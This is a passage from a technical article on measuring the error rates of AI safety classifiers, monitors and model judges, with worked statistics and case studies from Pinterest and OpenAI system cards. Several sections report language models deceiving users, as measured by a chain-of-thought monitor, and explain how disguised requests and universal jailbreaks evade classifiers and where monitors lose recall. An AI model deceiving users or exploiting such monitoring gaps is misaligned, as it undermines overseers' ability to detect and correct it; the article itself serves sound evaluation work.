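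In shadow mode, prevalence is more useful. The classifier removes nothing, so a sample of all traffic covers both the violations it flagged and the ones it missed. The operator can then calculate recall from three measured quantities:

recall = flag rate × precision / prevalence

In the running example, this is 0.058% × 14% / 0.01%, or about 80%. The formula still requires finding enough rare violations to estimate prevalence well, so it is mainly useful to an operator that already measures prevalence for other reasons.

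Prevalence also depends on the policy and on who applies it, as with Meta's figures for nudity on Instagram. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in the violative view rate in 2025 to stricter rules on online gambling. The NZ Herald pointed out that the rate depends on YouTube's own rulings, so it may fall if YouTube judges fewer videos to be violations. Google later commissioned and paid for *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), which assesses the statistical method, though a sound sampling method would not show whether the rulings were right.

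The most detailed public account of such a system comes from Pinterest. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe daily samples of between 10,000 and 100,000 items per policy, which a language model labels. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to:

views × (risk score^γ + ε)

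The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models, and the exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favors risky items. The small constant ε gives every viewed item some chance of selection, however safe it looks. The estimator divides by the selection probabilities, as in the example above. Items without a score, often new ones, get a typical score for the day so they can still be sampled.

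Pinterest uses γ = 1. For three policies, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as selecting by views alone. In a simulation with invented data, moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Moving to γ = 2 narrowed it by about another 15%, but γ = 4 made it 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Sampling at γ = 4 favors high scores so strongly that the rare low-scoring violation gets a very large weight when it is selected, and the effective sample size is about 1% of the nominal size.

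Dobi and colleagues also simulated a deterioration in the risk score. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the interval widened by up to 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed, so an operator relying on that diagnostic would have missed the problem. The share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so they recommend tracking it too.

The system is designed to detect week-to-week changes in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%. By the paper's approximation, to detect a 5% change, each day's labels must be as informative as a random sample containing nearly 900 violations. In the running example, a random sample with that many misses would need about 45 million unflagged exchanges, more than four days of traffic. Methods that work well for a platform's more common violations may therefore give very wide intervals for a classifier for something as rare as weapons development.

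User reports are a poor replacement for this work. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports, and noted that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. The problem is worse for chatbots, because the person who asked for the forbidden answer is often its only reader.

### Recall on known violations

An operator can avoid the search by testing the classifier on known violations from past incidents or from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system. If the true recall is 80%, a random sample of 64 known violations gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, the same as 640,000 random exchanges. But the result describes recall on the known violations, which may differ from those in live traffic.

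OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes a two-stage defense against biological misuse. A fast classifier detected content about biology, and a reasoning model then classified whether that content was dangerous enough to block. OpenAI tested the fast classifier on synthetically labeled data resembling production traffic. Its threshold was set to catch at least 95% of biology content, and it caught 96.0%. This test was feasible because biology is common enough to appear in a representative sample.

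Dangerous biology is much rarer, and OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately difficult set instead. The set included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk research, all labeled by biology experts. Recall was 83.8% and precision was 64.7%.

Recall on all production traffic could be higher or lower than 83.8%. The test cases were unusually hard, so the monitor may do better on cruder requests. But every jailbreak in the set was already known, so the monitor may do worse on methods that nobody at OpenAI had seen. The precision figure is even less informative about production, since dangerous content was presumably far more common in the test set than in real traffic.

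Comparing the monitor with its earlier version on this set would also be misleading. The earlier version has a recall of zero on the jailbreaks that were included because it missed them. Any new version that made somewhat different mistakes would catch some of these, even if it was no better overall and missed other attacks that the earlier version had caught.

The whole system catches about 80% of dangerous content, the product of the two recall figures, only if the fast classifier also sends 96% of the dangerous cases to the reasoning monitor. An attacker who disguises a question about a pathogen as something else may evade the fast classifier much more often than an ordinary biology student does, and the question would then never reach the reasoning monitor.

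The source of a test set can bias the recall estimate in other ways. A set built from the classifier's own past flags gives a recall of 100% unless the classifier has changed. A set built from another detector's flags leaves out whatever both detectors miss. Near-duplicates are also a problem, because a hundred variations on one jailbreak template may test little more than one would.

The effect of unknown violations on overall recall is easy to bound if the operator knows how common they are:

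recall = known share × recall on known kinds + unknown share × recall on unknown kinds

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of violations of known kinds, and these make up 60% of all violations in live traffic. Overall recall is then between 57% and 97%, depending on how many of the other violations it catches. In practice the operator doesn't know the 60% figure either, and can't learn it by testing on more examples of the known kinds.

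OpenAI's testing before launch shows that unknown attacks were a real concern. Over four rounds, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. (A universal attack is a single method that gets past the safeguards on many different questions.) OpenAI patched all seven, so recall on those attacks should now be close to 100%, but this is little evidence of recall on attacks that nobody has found yet. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that people might discover more universal jailbreaks after launch, and it relied partly on a bug bounty and on monitoring production traffic to find them.

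A set of known violations is still the easiest way to show that a classifier is bad. If the classifier misses half of the attacks in common circulation, the operator can fix that without estimating overall recall. The operator can also use the set to check that an update hasn't made the classifier miss violations it used to catch. To get a fairer idea of how the classifier handles new attacks, the operator can measure recall on each new batch before anyone uses that batch to train the classifier or adjust its threshold. This figure still covers only attacks that somebody found, but it isn't inflated by fixes made after their discovery.

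## Correcting for mistakes by human reviewers and model judges

The estimates so far assume that reviewers label every item correctly. When they review flagged items, a few mistakes have little effect on estimated precision. For example, a reviewer might wrongly mark 2% of harmless items as violations and miss 10% of real violations. Among 300 flagged items that include 42 violations, this reviewer would wrongly mark about five harmless items and miss about four violations. The reviewer would therefore count about 43 violations, and estimated precision would be 14.3% instead of 14%.

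In a search for misses, the same reviewer's mistakes would far outnumber the real violations. A random sample of 150,000 unflagged exchanges from the running example contains about three violations, and the reviewer would wrongly mark about 3,000 of the others as violations. Counting every mark as a real violation would give an estimate of about 200,000 misses a day instead of 200, and a recall of 0.4% instead of 80%.

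### Rereading the finds

The least time-consuming remedy is to have a second person reread everything the first one marked. That adds 25 hours to the 1,250 hours of the first reading. If the second reader makes the same kinds of mistakes independently of the first, about 60 false positives remain, and a third reader would cut them to about one. Each reader also misses a tenth of the real violations they read, so on average all three readers mark about 2.2 of the three real violations.

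The readers' mistakes probably won't be independent. A novelist's request for a poisoning scene, for example, may look like a violation to both readers. If the second reader confirms half of the first reader's false positives, 1,500 will remain. The last reader should therefore know the policy well and be able to see the whole conversation.

A common alternative is for two people to label every item separately and a third to settle disagreements, which amounts to a majority vote of three. If their errors are independent, the majority wrongly marks about 0.12% of harmless items as violations, or about 180 false finds in the 150,000 exchanges, and the labeling takes twice the reading time. But the majority catches 97% of real violations, compared with 73% when all three readers must agree. Majority voting therefore suits flagged items, where both kinds of mistake matter. For unflagged traffic,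 rereading the finds is the better method because false finds are the main problem.

The operator could also mix in test items with known answers, measure how often reviewers mark harmless ones as violations, and subtract the expected number of false positives. This can work for flagged items. For unflagged traffic, the measurement would have to be extremely precise, because only one exchange in 50,000 is a violation. By the rule of three, showing that reviewers wrongly mark fewer than one harmless item in 50,000 would take 150,000 harmless test items with no mistakes.

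### Agreement, adjudication and different readings of the policy

Two reviewers with the error rates above would agree on 94% of flagged items and 96% of unflagged ones. The second figure looks better but means almost nothing, because two people who each marked 2% of items at random would also agree 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

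Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each marked the same share of items but chose them at random. Kappa is 0.76 for the flagged items and below 0.001 for the unflagged ones, although the reviewers are equally careful with both. Like precision, kappa depends on prevalence, so a value measured on one kind of sample doesn't apply to another. A high kappa doesn't prove accuracy either, because two reviewers who learned the same misreading of the policy will agree on the items it makes them both get wrong.

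Adjudication means re-examining disputed items to decide who was right. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a model that checks ChatGPT's answers for factual errors. People assessed the same claims independently and agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Counting every disagreement as the model's mistake would therefore have overstated its error rate. However, inspecting only disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the model and the people share, so checking a random sample of agreed items is also worthwhile.

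Some disputes remain because experts read the policy differently. One expert may think that a ban on weapons instructions covers a detailed history of how an army made a nerve agent, and another may not. Suppose 60 of 300 flags are violations on the strict reading and 36 on the lenient one. Precision is then either 20% or 12%, and a majority vote would pick whichever reading more panelists held. The policy's owner has to choose a reading and write it down, and reviewers then have to relabel the affected items. Until that happens, the operator should report both figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people either agree or have already resolved their disagreements. The corrections below all need that assumption.

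### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the operator knows a classifier's recall and false-positive rate, it can solve the earlier flag-rate equation for prevalence:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

flag rate − false-positive rate = prevalence × (recall − false-positive rate)

Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

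prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the running example, this is (0.058% − 0.05%) / (80% − 0.05%), or about 0.01%, which is correct.

The estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate because most of the flags are false, so the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If a benchmark gave a false-positive rate of 0.055% instead of 0.05%, the estimated prevalence would fall by more than 60%, from about 1,000 violations a day to about 375. At 0.06%, it would be negative. A mistake about recall matters much less. Using 70% instead of 80% raises the estimate by only 14%.

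The operator would need about 770,000 known-harmless items to estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.005 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is more labeling than the 640,000 random reviews needed to measure recall directly. With a benchmark of 10,000 harmless items, the standard error of the estimated prevalence would be about 0.028 percentage points, nearly three times the prevalence itself.

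The same problem arises in medicine. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve of the women (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from another study in which one of 32 uninfected people tested positive.

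A negative estimate shows that the assumed error rates can't be right for this traffic. If a classifier flags 1% of a benchmark's harmless items but only 0.05% of live traffic, the benchmark's harmless items must be harder to classify than live ones. Edwards and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible error rates and discarding the combinations that produce negative estimates.

According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's original confidence interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In their simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels, this version's interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

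### Black-box shift estimation

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) presents black-box shift estimation, a machine-learning method for estimating how common each class is in new, unlabeled data. The method first uses labeled data to measure how often the classifier gives each output for each true class. It then finds the mix of classes that would produce the outputs seen on the new data. For a safety classifier with two classes, this means solving the same flag-rate equation, which gives the Rogan–Gladen formula. The method also works with more than two classes, so it is useful for a classifier that sorts violations into several categories and sometimes confuses them.

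Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the truth as the data grow, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate. With two classes, the classifier's recall only has to differ from its false-positive rate. But when those two rates are close, small errors in measuring them cause large errors in the estimate, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also points out.

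The proof assumes that only prevalence has changed, which isn't true in the biology example. When biology questions grow from 1% to 3% of harmless traffic, the flag rate rises to about 0.117% while the number of violations stays at 1,000. With the old false-positive rate, the formula gives about 8,400 violations.

### Combining a model judge with human labels

A model judge can read all 5,800 of the day's flags, but it makes its own mistakes. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that in safety assessment, expert ratings remain the standard for checking a model's. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data, uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's average. For precision, it works as follows:

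1. The judge labels every flag and calls 20% of them violations.
2. People label a random sample of 300 of those flags and call 14% of them violations.
3. On the same 300 flags, the judge's figure is 19%, so it overstates precision by 5 percentage points.
4. Subtracting that error from the judge's overall figure gives 20% − 5%, or 15%.

The correction works whatever mistakes the judge makes, provided that the human labels are correct and the 300 flags are a random sample of the same log. If the operator chooses items for human review based on earlier labels, it needs a different version of the method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying the method to AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling scheme.

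The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = (variance of judge label − human label) / human-labeled items + (variance of judge label) / judged items

Labels count as 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless item. With thousands of judged items, the sampling error in the judge's average label is small, so the width of the interval depends mostly on how often the judge and the human reviewers disagree about individual items. The method subtracts the judge's average error, so that error doesn't matter by itself.

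Two judges could both produce the figures above. The better one wrongly marks 18 of the 258 harmless flags and overlooks 3 of the 42 violations. The worse one wrongly marks 33 and overlooks 18. Both call 57 of the 300 flags violations, but the better judge disagrees with people on 21 items and the worse judge on 51. The table gives estimated precision, with approximate 95% margins in percentage points:

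| Method | Better judge | Worse judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 14.0% ± 3.9 | 14.0% ± 3.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 15.0% ± 3.1 | 15.0% ± 4.7 |
| PPI++ | 14.6% ± 2.6 | 14.3% ± 3.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 15.2% ± 3.6 | 16.3% ± 9.7 |

With the worse judge, prediction-powered inference gives a wider interval than ignoring the judge altogether. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge an adjustable weight:

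estimate = human average + weight × (judge's average on all flags − judge's average on the human-labeled flags)

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight here is about 0.64 for the better judge and 0.33 for the worse one.

In the Rogan–Gladen row, the judge is the imperfect test, and its recall and false-positive rate come from the 300 human-labeled flags. These are 93% and 7% for the better judge, and 57% and 13% for the worse one. Rogan–Gladen divides by the difference between the two rates, and the worse judge's small difference magnifies every error. The ordering in the table agrees with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The paper also shows that for yes-or-no labels,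 PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance any method can reach without further assumptions.

Even a good judge can replace only a limited number of human labels. With the better judge and PPI++, the 300 human labels are worth about 660. Letting the judge label an unlimited number of flags would raise that only to about 710. In *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, adding 5,000 judged items to 200 human-labeled ones narrowed the interval only from 9.4 to 8.0 percentage points because the judge had a high false-positive rate.

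The Rogan–Gladen correction helps only if the judge is very accurate. Lee and colleagues derived the condition under which the corrected estimate beats an estimate from a plain random sample with the same number of human labels. By their formula, a judge with equal error rates on both classes must be right about 91% of the time when 14% of items are violations, and 99.99% of the time when 0.01% are. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

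A judge cannot fix the recall estimate either. People reviewing a random sample of 3,000 unflagged exchanges would probably find none of the 200 misses, so the operator would learn nothing about how many violations the judge overlooks.

### Reusing old human labels

Human labels are expensive, so an operator will be tempted to reuse last quarter's. Suppose precision has doubled from 14% to 28% since people labeled the 300 flags, while the better judge's recall and false-positive rate are unchanged. The judge now classifies 31% of flags as violations. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct figure, 28%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 5-point error and gives 26%. PPI++ gives only about 22%, because it puts more weight on the old labels. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, despite its higher variance.

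That advantage disappears if the judge's own error rates change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether a judge's error rates stay the same when it grades a different model's answers. It used Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate and is the quantity that Rogan–Gladen divides by. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09, barely better than guessing, for answers from Gemma 3. On mathematics questions, the values were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

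Using one set of judge error rates for both models sometimes made the less accurate model look better. In one case, the corrected estimate of the difference in accuracy was negative with high confidence, but the true difference was positive. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough gap in J made the corrected comparison worse than the raw judge output. An operator who updates the guarded model should therefore label some of the new model's responses before reusing the judge's old error rates.

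### OpenAI's deception monitor

OpenAI used a monitor to compare how often two of its models deceived users, meaning that they misrepresented their reasoning or actions. The monitor reads the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. On conversations representative of production traffic, it flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%, but on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations.

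Multiplying each flag rate by precision and dividing by recall gives a prevalence of 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking, assuming that precision is 81% on production traffic for both models. But if the monitor has the same recall and false-positive rate for both, its precision would be higher for the model that deceives more often, so it can't be 81% for both.

Using Rogan–Gladen instead requires the false-positive rate, which depends on what share of the internal dataset was deceptive:

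false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × deceptive share / (1 − deceptive share)

The system card doesn't give that share. These are the results for several possible values:

| Deceptive share of the dataset | Implied false-positive rate | Prevalence for o3 | Prevalence for gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | below zero |
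| 50% | 19.7% | below zero | below zero |

If half of the dataset's conversations were deceptive, as in many test sets, the monitor's false-positive rate on the dataset was about ten times the highest rate possible on gpt-5-thinking's production traffic. The dataset's honest conversations would then have been much harder to classify than ordinary ones, and the monitor's precision on the dataset would be a poor guide to its precision in production.

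If recall on production traffic is 84%, prevalence is at most 5.7% for o3 and 2.5% for gpt-5-thinking, whatever share of the flags is correct. The flag rates alone give no lower limit, since in principle every flag could be false.

The comparison between the models is more reliable. If the monitor has the same error rates for both, the false flags largely cancel when one flag rate is subtracted from the other. With a recall of 84%, deception fell by 3.2 to 3.3 percentage points. The relative drop was at least 56%, because a constant rate of false flags makes the relative improvement look smaller.

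The assumption of equal error rates is the weak point, because Fiedler's judges varied so much between models. In tests that OpenAI added to the card in April 2026, gpt-5-thinking's reasoning was on average easier to monitor than o3's. If that also holds for deception, the monitor caught a larger share of the newer model's deception, and the real improvement was bigger than it appears from the flag rates.

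In the next comparison, the bias may run in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking "was deceptive 1.6% of the time" in production traffic, slightly less often than GPT-5. That figure is also a monitor's flag rate, and the card gives no precision or recall with it. OpenAI later found the model's reasoning somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5's. If there were no false flags, a fall in recall from 84% to 64% would lower the flag rate from 2.1% to 1.6% even if the rate of deception stayed the same.

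Human labels from production would settle most of this. Reviewing 300 flags from each model would estimate that model's precision to within about 5 percentage points. Misses would be much easier to find than in the running example, because deception is far more common. At a prevalence of 2% and a recall of 84%, 3,000 random unflagged responses would contain about ten misses. A reviewer who wrongly marks 2% of honest responses would add about 60 false finds, so somebody would have to reread every response the reviewer marked.

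Grader mistakes are harder to correct for when the behavior is rarer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a model grader marked extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses in production. A grader that wrongly marks one harmless response in 20,000 would mark 5 per 100,000 even if there were no extremist content. The paper describes its graders as validated but possibly imperfect. At 4.6 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 responses would contain about 32 marked ones, which a person could reread in 15 minutes. That would show how many of the marks were right, but finding the violations the grader missed would still require searching the nearly 700,000 unmarked responses.

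## Estimating errors from confidence scores and agreement between detectors

An operator that can't label its traffic still has the classifier's logged scores and can run other detectors on the same exchanges. Several methods estimate error rates from these scores and the detectors' outputs. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing labels, and when violations are rare, a small departure from that assumption can change the estimate greatly.

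### Why every label-free estimate needs an assumption

Suppose 1,000 of the exchanges that the classifier in the running example passed contain a new slang term. Recall is 80% if the term means a cooking ingredient and all 1,000 are harmless, but 40% if it means a nerve-agent precursor and all 1,000 are violations. As with any change in meaning, the log is identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the log gives the same estimate for both and is wrong in at least one.

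Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even an operator who knows the benchmark's distribution, labels included, and the exact distribution of live inputs can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if its assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for p(y | x), the chance that each live input is a violation. If two versions of p(y | x) remain possible, a classifier could pass the inputs where the first version makes a violation more likely and flag those where it makes one less likely. That classifier would make more errors under the first version than under the second, but the operator would observe the same data under both and so couldn't tell which error rate is correct.

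No single method can be right both when only prevalence has changed and when only the mix of inputs has changed. For example, suppose that on a benchmark, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless items and 2 for violations. Half the items are violations, and the classifier flags everything above 1. In production, the overall score distribution matches a mixture of 90% the benchmark's harmless distribution and 10% its violation distribution. If violations have become rarer without changing in character, precision is 37%. If an item with a given score is as likely to be a violation as it was on the benchmark, precision is 77%. The scores fit both explanations, so the operator has to decide between them from knowledge of the traffic. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most label-free methods assume that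 p(y | x) hasn't changed.

An operator who doesn't want to choose can compute bounds instead. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023) points out that precision and recall depend on the same unknown, the share of traffic that is both flagged and a violation. It computes the lowest and highest values compatible with what is known, including how simple signals such as keyword rules relate to the correct label. Without such signals, the method gives the same kind of bounds as the flag counts did earlier.

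### Averaging calibrated scores

If scores are calibrated, 100 items scored 0.3 contain about 30 violations, so adding up scores counts violations. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives the formulas, which work for any two-class problem:

- estimated true flags = sum of the scores of flagged items
- estimated false flags = sum of (1 − score) over flagged items
- estimated misses = sum of the scores of unflagged items

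Estimated precision is then the average score among flags, and estimated recall is the true flags divided by the true flags plus the misses.

Raw scores can be badly off. The 5,800 flags in the running example have an average score of 0.69, going by the midpoints of the score bands used earlier, but their precision is 14%. Replacing each score with the share of violations that reviewers found in its band gives the correct precision. This is a form of calibration, but it used labels from live traffic. Without those labels, the operator has to calibrate on a benchmark.

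A classifier calibrated on a balanced benchmark overstates the probability of a violation in traffic where violations are rare. On the benchmark, a score of 0.99 means the odds are 99 to 1 that the item is a violation. When one exchange in 10,000 is a violation, the same score means odds of only about 1 to 100, and a score must exceed 0.9999 for a violation to be more likely than not. The operator can correct for this difference in prevalence if it knows the live prevalence and nothing else has changed.

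*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that calibrating scores, estimating prevalence and estimating accuracy on new data are equivalent problems, so a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two. Averaging scores therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of estimating error rates, because the scores must be calibrated on live traffic. The experiments also show that a method can do well under one kind of shift and badly under another. TransCal, a calibration method, gave the best prevalence estimates when the inputs moved from one kind of review to another, but had the worst average rank of the thirteen methods compared when only prevalence changed.

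Misses are even harder to estimate this way than precision. The 9,994,200 unflagged exchanges in the running example contain 200 misses, so their calibrated scores should average 0.00002. If the scores are too high by 0.0001 on average, the estimated number of misses rises from 200 to about 1,200, and estimated recall falls from 80% to 40%.

Guard models are nowhere near that well calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident, with significant miscalibration under jailbreak attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured newer guards by expected calibration error, the average gap between a guard's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, and the best guard averaged 0.0875. The gap is presumably much smaller on plainly harmless traffic than on benchmark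 items, but it would have to be thousands of times smaller for the sum to give a usable count of misses. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers, yet it made considerably more mistakes with over 90% confidence than the best-calibrated guard. When such a mistake is a violation passed as safe, it adds almost nothing to the estimated misses.

### Thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need calibrated scores, called average thresholded confidence. Confidence here means the probability that the classifier gives to its own decision, so an item scored 0.1 and passed has a confidence of 0.9. The method has two steps:

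1. On a labeled benchmark, find the confidence t for which the share of items below t equals the classifier's error rate.
2. On live traffic, count the share of items with confidence below t, and report that as the error rate.

If a classifier gets 10% of benchmark items wrong, the method sets a confidence threshold t so that 10% of all benchmark items fall below it. If 4% of live items then fall below t, the estimated live error rate is 4%. The method assumes only that the number of items below t still equals the number of errors when the data change, so the items below t don't have to be the ones the classifier got wrong.

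That assumption held well in many of the tests. On Amazon reviews from new users, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. In the most relevant test, on a dataset of toxic online comments called CivilComments, the error was 7.1 points, compared with 11.0 for averaging confidence scores after calibration. All the methods did worse on subgroups that were missing from the training data. The error of thresholded confidence rose from 4.2 points for familiar subgroups to 11.4 for new ones on a collection of images of living things, and from 10.3 to 18.3 on a collection of objects. A new style of jailbreak is also a new subgroup, so the estimates are likely to be least accurate when one appears, which is when an operator most needs them.

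### From accuracy to precision

An error of 1.6 points in estimated accuracy is impressive for a classifier that is 80% or 90% accurate. But the classifier in the running example is 99.95% accurate, and 1.6% of its traffic is 160,000 exchanges a day, almost 28 times as many as it flags, so an estimate with that margin of error is compatible with any precision and any recall.

The operator could apply thresholded confidence to the flags alone. In the running example, the classifier made 8,005 flags on the balanced benchmark, five of them false. The threshold t would be set so that five of these flags had confidence below it, and would therefore depend on a handful of items. On live traffic, 86% of flags are false, so the estimate would be right only if 86% of live flags fell below t, with lower confidence than almost every benchmark flag.

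Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested how well confidence-based methods estimate measures other than accuracy. Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single adjustment can make average confidence match accuracy while leaving both kinds of class wrong. The team therefore fitted a separate adjustment for each predicted class and averaged several confidence measures. These are the average errors, in percentage points, over three image-classification tasks and 197 kinds of shift:

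| Quantity estimated | Best earlier method | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Recall | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

So a method that estimated accuracy to within about 3 points was off by 24 points on precision. Safety traffic would be even harder because the traffic itself is imbalanced. In two of the three tasks, the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, but the test images were evenly balanced. In the running example, harmless exchanges outnumber violations in the traffic by 9,999 to 1.

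Li and colleagues advise that when the positive class is extremely rare or prevalence has changed, the precision estimate should be treated as only a rough indication and confirmed with a modest labeled sample. This seems clearly right for precision, since reviewing 300 flags takes 2.5 hours and gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

Some other methods depend even more on balance between classes. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) combines confidence with how evenly a model's predictions spread across classes. Its estimates were inaccurate on extremely unbalanced test sets, where thresholded confidence was more stable. A safety classifier that works properly puts nearly everything in one class, so an even spread would suggest errors.

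### Agreement as a proxy for accuracy

Two models that give different answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right, so disagreement reveals some errors without labels. The simplest method trains two copies of a classifier with different random seeds and uses their disagreement rate as the error estimate. This works if the copies make different mistakes often enough, but under distribution shift they often don't. On CivilComments, Garg and colleagues found this estimate was off by 16.7 points, more than twice the error of thresholded confidence.

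Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more reliable pattern. They measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed on familiar data and how often the same pairs agreed on shifted data. For many kinds of shift, the points lay close to a straight line after a standard rescaling. The networks' accuracies on the two datasets also lay on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The operator can fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels on the new data, and then use it for accuracy:

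Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on benchmark) + intercept

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On one set of satellite images, the line fitted to agreement rates had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a network with 90% accuracy on the benchmark, this line predicts 86.5% accuracy on the new images. The line fitted to true accuracies predicts 85.5%.

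Unlike most label-free methods, this one lets operators see when not to trust its estimates, because the agreement points are scattered instead of forming a line. On the datasets where agreement formed a clear line, the average estimation error was at most 2%. On images of cancer tissue, neither accuracy nor agreement formed a line. However, the match between the accuracy and agreement lines is an empirical finding about neural networks, and it did not hold for other kinds of model, such as random forests and logistic regression.

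When violations are rare, the overall agreement rate depends almost entirely on harmless traffic. Suppose two detectors each have a recall of 80% and make independent errors. Of the 1,000 violations in the running example, both catch 640 and both miss 40, so they agree on 680. If both detectors missed every violation, they would agree on all 1,000, and overall agreement would rise slightly.

A related approach works out each model's error rate from agreement rates alone. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), by Platanios and colleagues, develops a line of work that began this way. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

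agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

Rearranging gives 2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Three models have three pairwise agreement rates, which is enough to solve for three error rates:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

For example, if the first model agrees with the second 82% of the time and with the third 74% of the time, and the second and third agree 74% of the time, the first model's error rate is 10%. The calculation also assumes that each model is right more often than wrong, since otherwise the square root could have either sign.

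*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises these equations for discarding information, because an agreement rate doesn't distinguish items that both models flagged from items that both passed. That distinction is essential for a safety classifier because, when violations are rare, a single error rate is nearly the same as the false-positive rate and is almost no use for estimating recall.

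### Latent class models

Latent class models use the full pattern of decisions. They treat the correct label as a hidden variable and look for the error rates that best explain which detectors flagged which exchanges. If the detectors' errors are independent, the chance that A and B flag an exchange and C passes it is:

prevalence × recall_A × recall_B × (1 − recall_C) + (1 − prevalence) × FPR_A × FPR_B × (1 − FPR_C)

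Three detectors can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the log gives seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three recalls, three false-positive rates and the prevalence. With two detectors, there are only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

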